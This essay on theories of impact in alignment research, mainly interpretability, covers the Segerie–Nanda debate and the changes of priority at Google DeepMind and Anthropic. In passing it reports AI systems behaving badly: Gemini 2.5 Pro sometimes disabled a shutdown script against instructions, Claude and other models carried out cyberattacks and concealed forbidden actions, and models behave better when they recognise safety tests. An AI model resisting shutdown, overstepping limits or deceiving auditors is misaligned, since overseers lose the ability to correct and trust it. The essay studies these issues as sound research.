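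A speaker who presents a project as ordinary work on reliability, but took it up out of fear of human extinction, may be hiding their motive. A listener who learns this later may feel tricked, particularly if they already suspected the field of recruiting. Hobbhahn's habit of mentioning existential risk only when asked is open to this objection. A commenter on his report went further and recommended adjusting the moral and political framing to the listeners' ideology, with algorithmic bias for the left and censorship for libertarians. A speaker who did that might give reasons unrelated to why they did the work.

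Two conditions largely answer the worry. The opening reason has to be true, so that the result would be useful for that reason even if the larger fear turned out to be mistaken. The speaker also has to give the larger reason during the talk, without waiting to be asked. One sentence is enough, such as "I work on this because I think a model that can deceive its auditors could eventually become impossible to control." Listeners can then reject that belief and still accept the result. This fits Hobbhahn's advice to "explain don't convince", by which he meant telling people why some researchers worry and letting them draw their own conclusions.

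Stating the larger reason also helps listeners who want to contribute. Hobbhahn noticed that many of them were more interested in redescribing their existing research as safety work than in changing it. Someone who has heard only about reliability cannot tell which reliability problems are relevant to the danger that concerns the speaker.

### Openings for three audiences

Alignment specialists already know why deception matters, so the opening should identify the threat model, the intended use and the assumption most likely to fail. For the invented classifier, it might be:

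> "This is a tool for auditing finished models for deception. It works only if lies look different from honest mistakes in the activations, which we haven't shown yet. Today I'll show how well it detects false statements of any kind."

Other machine-learning researchers need a technical problem they recognise, a concrete case and plain terms. In Field's survey, 58% had at most heard of "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. The speaker should also connect the work to methods the audience already uses, and leave the larger stakes until after the result:

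> "Models can now recognise some safety tests and behave better during them, so good answers may be weak evidence of how they'll behave after release. We trained a linear classifier to detect false statements from a model's activations. I'll compare it with reading the answers."

For policymakers, the evidence is weakest. Government representatives contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, but people who join such a project are already interested in the subject. The advice here is therefore an inference from what a theory of impact contains. Policymakers make decisions, so the opening should start with the decision that the result could affect, then say who would act on it and how far they could rely on it:

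> "You are deciding whether companies must check new models for deception before release. Our tool could show auditors which statements to examine. If one statement in a hundred were false, only about one warning in seven would be right, so the number of warnings should not decide whether a model passes."

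## Whether stating a theory of impact improves research

A speaker who tells policymakers that only one warning in seven would be right invites them to question the tool, and working out that figure might also lead the speaker to build a different tool. Other people can find the weak step in a theory of impact while the researcher carries on as before, and a researcher can change direction after writing a theory that nobody else reads. The evidence that theories help critics is fairly good. The evidence that they redirect research comes mostly from teams' accounts of their own decisions, in which test results and new behaviour in AI models mattered more than the written theory.

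### The argument over Nanda's list

In 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught AI safety to newcomers, went through Nanda's list of theories of impact for interpretability and rejected nearly all of them. He had once given a talk on the risks of AI, followed by a presentation on interpretability, and a listener asked what the point of interpretability was. The listener had apparently not heard how the research would reduce those risks.

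Segerie's most general objection was that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. Companies at the time checked their models by questioning them and examining the answers. People had also found jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, without needing to look inside the model. He thought a model would have to write out much of its reasoning to plan anything really dangerous, and that reading that reasoning would be far easier than interpreting the model's activations.

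He also objected to what he considered the field's main motivation, the theory that auditors could use interpretability to catch deception. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger had described eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two helped against deception. Segerie thought the field had reached level two. He also cited Hubinger's more worrying point that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when auditors inspect it. Just as a factory cleaning robot doesn't plan what it would do in a jungle, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plans to seize it. Auditors could then read all of the model's thoughts and find nothing incriminating. Better tools wouldn't solve this problem, which makes it the hardest of his objections to answer.

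Some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model, meaning every concept it represents internally, and look for dangerous ones. Segerie replied that a feature isn't dangerous by itself. A feature that responds to guns could belong to a model that would help a murderer or to one that just recognises guns in photographs.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, strongly disagreed with this way of judging research. He argued that nobody could have described the useful applications of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical uses. He thought interpretability looked like the best route to a principled understanding of how neural networks work, and that this was reason enough to pursue it. Segerie answered that this argument proves too much, since people can only judge whether a research direction is promising by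 examining its particular difficulties. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind gave a more modest defence, saying he saw his team's work mainly as a bet on creating new abilities that alignment techniques could later build on.

Nanda later wrote that he largely agreed with Ngo and Shah. He went back and forth on how much to think about theories of impact day to day, but he preferred keeping several in mind to reasoning backwards from "a specific and fragile theory of change."

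Keeping several theories in mind protects a researcher only if the theories don't all depend on the same weak step. Suppose each of three theories has a weak step with a one in four chance of holding, and the rest of the theory has a two in three chance. Each theory then has a one in six chance of working. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one works is 42%. If they share the weak step, the chance is only 24%, and adding more theories that share it can never raise the chance above 25%. Several entries on Nanda's list share a step, because auditors, regulators and rival developers would all need a tool that can reliably tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

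Publishing the list let Segerie say which step he doubted, and let others answer him on that step. It didn't settle whether people should work on interpretability. One reader who was considering doing more interpretability work read Segerie's post to see whether it would change their mind, and reported that it mostly hadn't. Segerie also complained that too many newcomers chose interpretability, citing a 2023 training course where 14 of the 16 final projects were about it. Someone who had run the course replied that those projects were meant to teach engineering, so their theories of impact were irrelevant.

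### Two teams change course

In July 2025 Nanda, who by then ran Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer AI models completely. In December his team announced that it had given up that goal in favor of work aimed more directly at making artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most tasks) turn out well.

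The team had wanted this outcome all along, but it had pursued general understanding and hoped that safety would benefit. Google DeepMind now recommends starting a focused project with a theory of impact, then choosing an intermediate goal and a "proxy task", a test on today's models that measures progress towards that goal. To check a proxy task, researchers ask themselves whether succeeding at it would convince them that they were closer to the goal.

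The team's experience with sparse autoencoders shows why it wanted such tests. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into many components, in the hope that each one corresponds to a concept people can understand. The team spent much of 2024 working on these tools and measured how accurately the components reproduced the original activations. The accuracy improved, but nobody knew how much accuracy was enough or how the remaining error would affect any use of the tool.

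The team learned more when it tried to put the components to use. Its prediction that a classifier built from understandable components would work better on unfamiliar data was largely false. Attempts to remove particular knowledge from models also went poorly. The components were still good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has facts about. The team concluded that the method was useful but didn't justify the effort the field was putting into it, and moved people to other work.

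This is the best evidence here that a theory of impact can redirect research, but other factors contributed. The team had a reason to work on sparse autoencoders from the beginning, and for months that reason gave it no grounds to stop. It changed direction after choosing particular uses for them and testing those uses. AI models had also changed by 2025, and showed behaviour, such as recognising tests, that researchers could previously only speculate about. The team wrote its own account in hindsight, so we can't tell from it how quickly the same people would have changed course without thinking about impact.

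The new approach affected what the team worked on. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being told to allow the shutdown. The researchers wanted to know whether it did this from a desire to survive or for a more ordinary reason. They read the model's written reasoning and found that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that the shutdown took priority over the maths, it always complied. They stopped there, without studying its activations.

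Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main aim had been to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how these work together. The team now puts more effort into research that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It looks for misaligned thinking that models don't express in words, and traces the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic science.

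Events outside the team prompted much of this change. Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and had tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team has put a lot of work into finding out why, which often depends on what the model was "thinking" at the time. Models have also become better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey's update therefore shows a team changing its theory of impact to fit new circumstances, but it doesn't show that writing the theory down caused the change.

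The shutdown experiment supports Segerie's view that simpler methods often suffice, but the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts against it. The model's answers had become misleading, and Google DeepMind could think of no method likely to do better than changing the activations. Segerie's preferred alternative has also become less reliable, because models now leave more of their reasoning unwritten. In 2023 he was confident that they would need to write out their reasoning for the foreseeable future, and concluded that interpretability wasn't urgent. Lindsey sees the change as a reason to hurry.

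Segerie later said that some of his claims were out of date and that he had become more hopeful about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders. DeepMind's team had become less hopeful about the same method. People could use a written theory to identify what they disagreed about, but they still had to decide which evidence counted.

### Research that comes before its use

Ngo made a stronger version of his argument in a comment on Google DeepMind's statement. He wrote that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of impact in advance for the most important breakthroughs. Newton, for example, would have had to predict how mechanics would change the world before he had invented it. Ngo also asked readers to imagine Newton considering only plans that he expected to work within ten years, roughly the period in which the DeepMind team wants its research to pay off.

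Asking for a theory of impact also affects which projects look good. Someone improving an existing audit can say in a sentence who will use it and what decision it will inform. Someone trying to work out what it means for a neural network to have a goal might eventually help everyone in alignment, but can't yet name a decision that the answer would change. A supervisor comparing the two will tend to prefer the audit, even if the other project has a small chance of mattering far more. A field that always chooses this way may accumulate modest improvements and never find the idea that would have made them unnecessary. Ngo thinks something like this has already happened, and that large parts of the field no longer try to solve misalignment.

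The Google DeepMind team concedes that he may be right about where the biggest insights come from, and its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work there should be. But the team expects researchers to do too much of such work anyway, because they enjoy it.

Newton and Darwin are also a biased sample, as Hamming's great scientists were. One researcher who replied to Ngo thought that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Another pointed out that curiosity had driven AI research for most of its history, and so had helped to create the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had at least tried to understand thinking, and that the field later pursued results that were easier to measure instead. He admitted that such a story is easy to fit after the fact.

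Wentworth, who tells alignment researchers to work on the hardest problems, also advises them to have an intuitive story about what they are looking for, because it helps them decide where to look. Researchers can measure countless things in a neural network, and without such a story they have little basis for choosing among them. But a story about what might be there is different from a theory of impact, since someone could have had a good intuitive story about electricity without imagining a motor. Ngo could therefore accept Wentworth's advice and still object to asking what every project is for.

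A better reason to ask for a theory of impact is that alignment is an immature field. In an established field, newcomers inherit problems that earlier researchers found worthwhile, and users complain when the results don't work. Alignment researchers often work on methods for AI systems that don't exist yet, so a project can be useless for years before anyone notices. They therefore need to think about impact more deliberately. But a theory of impact is also more likely to be wrong in an immature field, so it is more important to keep checking the theory than to write a detailed one at the start.

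Google DeepMind suggests a way to do this for exploratory research, which aims to understand something before anyone can say how the result will be used. Researchers start with a subject that looks useful for several reasons, such as the behaviour of a current model, and follow their curiosity for a fixed time. The team aims for two weeks, but allows longer where experiments are slow. Researchers look for a task on which their findings make a difference only at the end, so they don't need to predict what they will find. If they can't think of a task, they should extend the time only once.

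Two weeks would have been too short for Darwin, and it may also be too short for good interpretability research. DeepMind describes Lindsey's team, before its change of priorities, as unusually successful at exploratory projects, although it found objective tasks more useful as a final check than as a guide. Its researchers would take an interesting question, such as what character a model adopts when it acts as an assistant, and try things until they understood what was happening.

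A final check can still favour the wrong work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* says that interpretability methods require more resources than simpler ones but have to compete with them on the same tasks. The work that continues is then whatever scored well, which may not be what taught people the most. DeepMind's answer is to use tasks that require understanding. In one, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and other researchers tried to discover it. Using such tasks is much better than testing only whether a method improves a model's behaviour, but it works only for kinds of understanding that researchers already know how to test.

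### When someone requires a theory

The researchers in these disputes chose to explain what their work was for, whereas applicants who have to explain it to get money have a reason to exaggerate. Jennifer Chubb and Richard Watermeyer interviewed 50 academics in Britain and Australia, for a study published in 2017, about the impact statements in grant applications, which describe how the proposed research should benefit society. Some admitted embellishing theirs, which Chubb and Watermeyer blame on fierce competition for funding. Fifty interviews can show that this happens and why, but not how common it is.

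Alignment researchers face similar requirements. MATS, a programme that trains people for alignment research, has asked participants to write research plans that include a threat model and a theory of impact. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. It replaced the statement with a checklist the following year. Writing such a plan or statement may help someone who has never thought about the impact of their work. But an applicant who believes that a vivid story will win them a place has little reason to mention that the most important step in their plan probably won't work.

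Even a voluntary statement can raise suspicion. Google DeepMind's team expects readers to think it changed course to prove itself useful to Google. It denies this and notes that people outside AI companies had argued for much the same approach. Although readers can't check the team's motives, they can see whether it reports results that count against its own earlier work, as it did with sparse autoencoders.

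Funders could reduce the temptation to exaggerate by asking applicants which step is most likely to fail and how the project would find out, rather than how much good the project will do. Applicants have an incentive to give a large estimate of the good, but a specific answer about what might fail shows more knowledge. This helps only if reviewers don't mark applicants down for being honest about weak steps.

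### How to state a theory without inflating it

Researchers can state a theory of impact honestly by giving their confidence in it, naming its weakest step and saying what result would make them drop it. Anthropic did some of this in February 2026, when it set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks. The method had to get past its filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people to find such weaknesses. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by 1 January 2027 and promised a report comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October.

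The date and the comparison make this much easier to check than a promise to improve security. But "moderate confidence" is compatible with success or failure, and Anthropic judged the result itself. Its confidence also applied only to building the method. Stopping an attacker with it is a later step in the theory of impact, and may be much less certain.

Estimating a probability for each step makes it harder for a researcher to treat confidence in the experiment as confidence in the whole theory, even though the estimates will be rough guesses. Someone who is 80% confident in each of five independent steps should be only about 33% confident that all five will hold.

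The team with the invented lie classifier might write:

> "We're about 80% confident that our classifier will detect false statements on unfamiliar subjects, but only about 30% confident that it can tell lies from honest mistakes, which is the weakest step. In March, another team will give us a model they've trained to lie about one subject. If the classifier catches fewer than half of the lies, or flags honest mistakes as often as lies, we'll stop developing it for audits."

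A 30% chance may be worth taking if the test takes few resources and no one else has a better way to catch lies. To answer Segerie's most general objection, the team should also try simply questioning the model, and drop the classifier if that works just as well. It should set these conditions before seeing any results, because people who have spent months on a classifier will be tempted to decide that 45% is close enough. Google DeepMind recommends reviewing a project on a fixed date with someone who isn't working on it.
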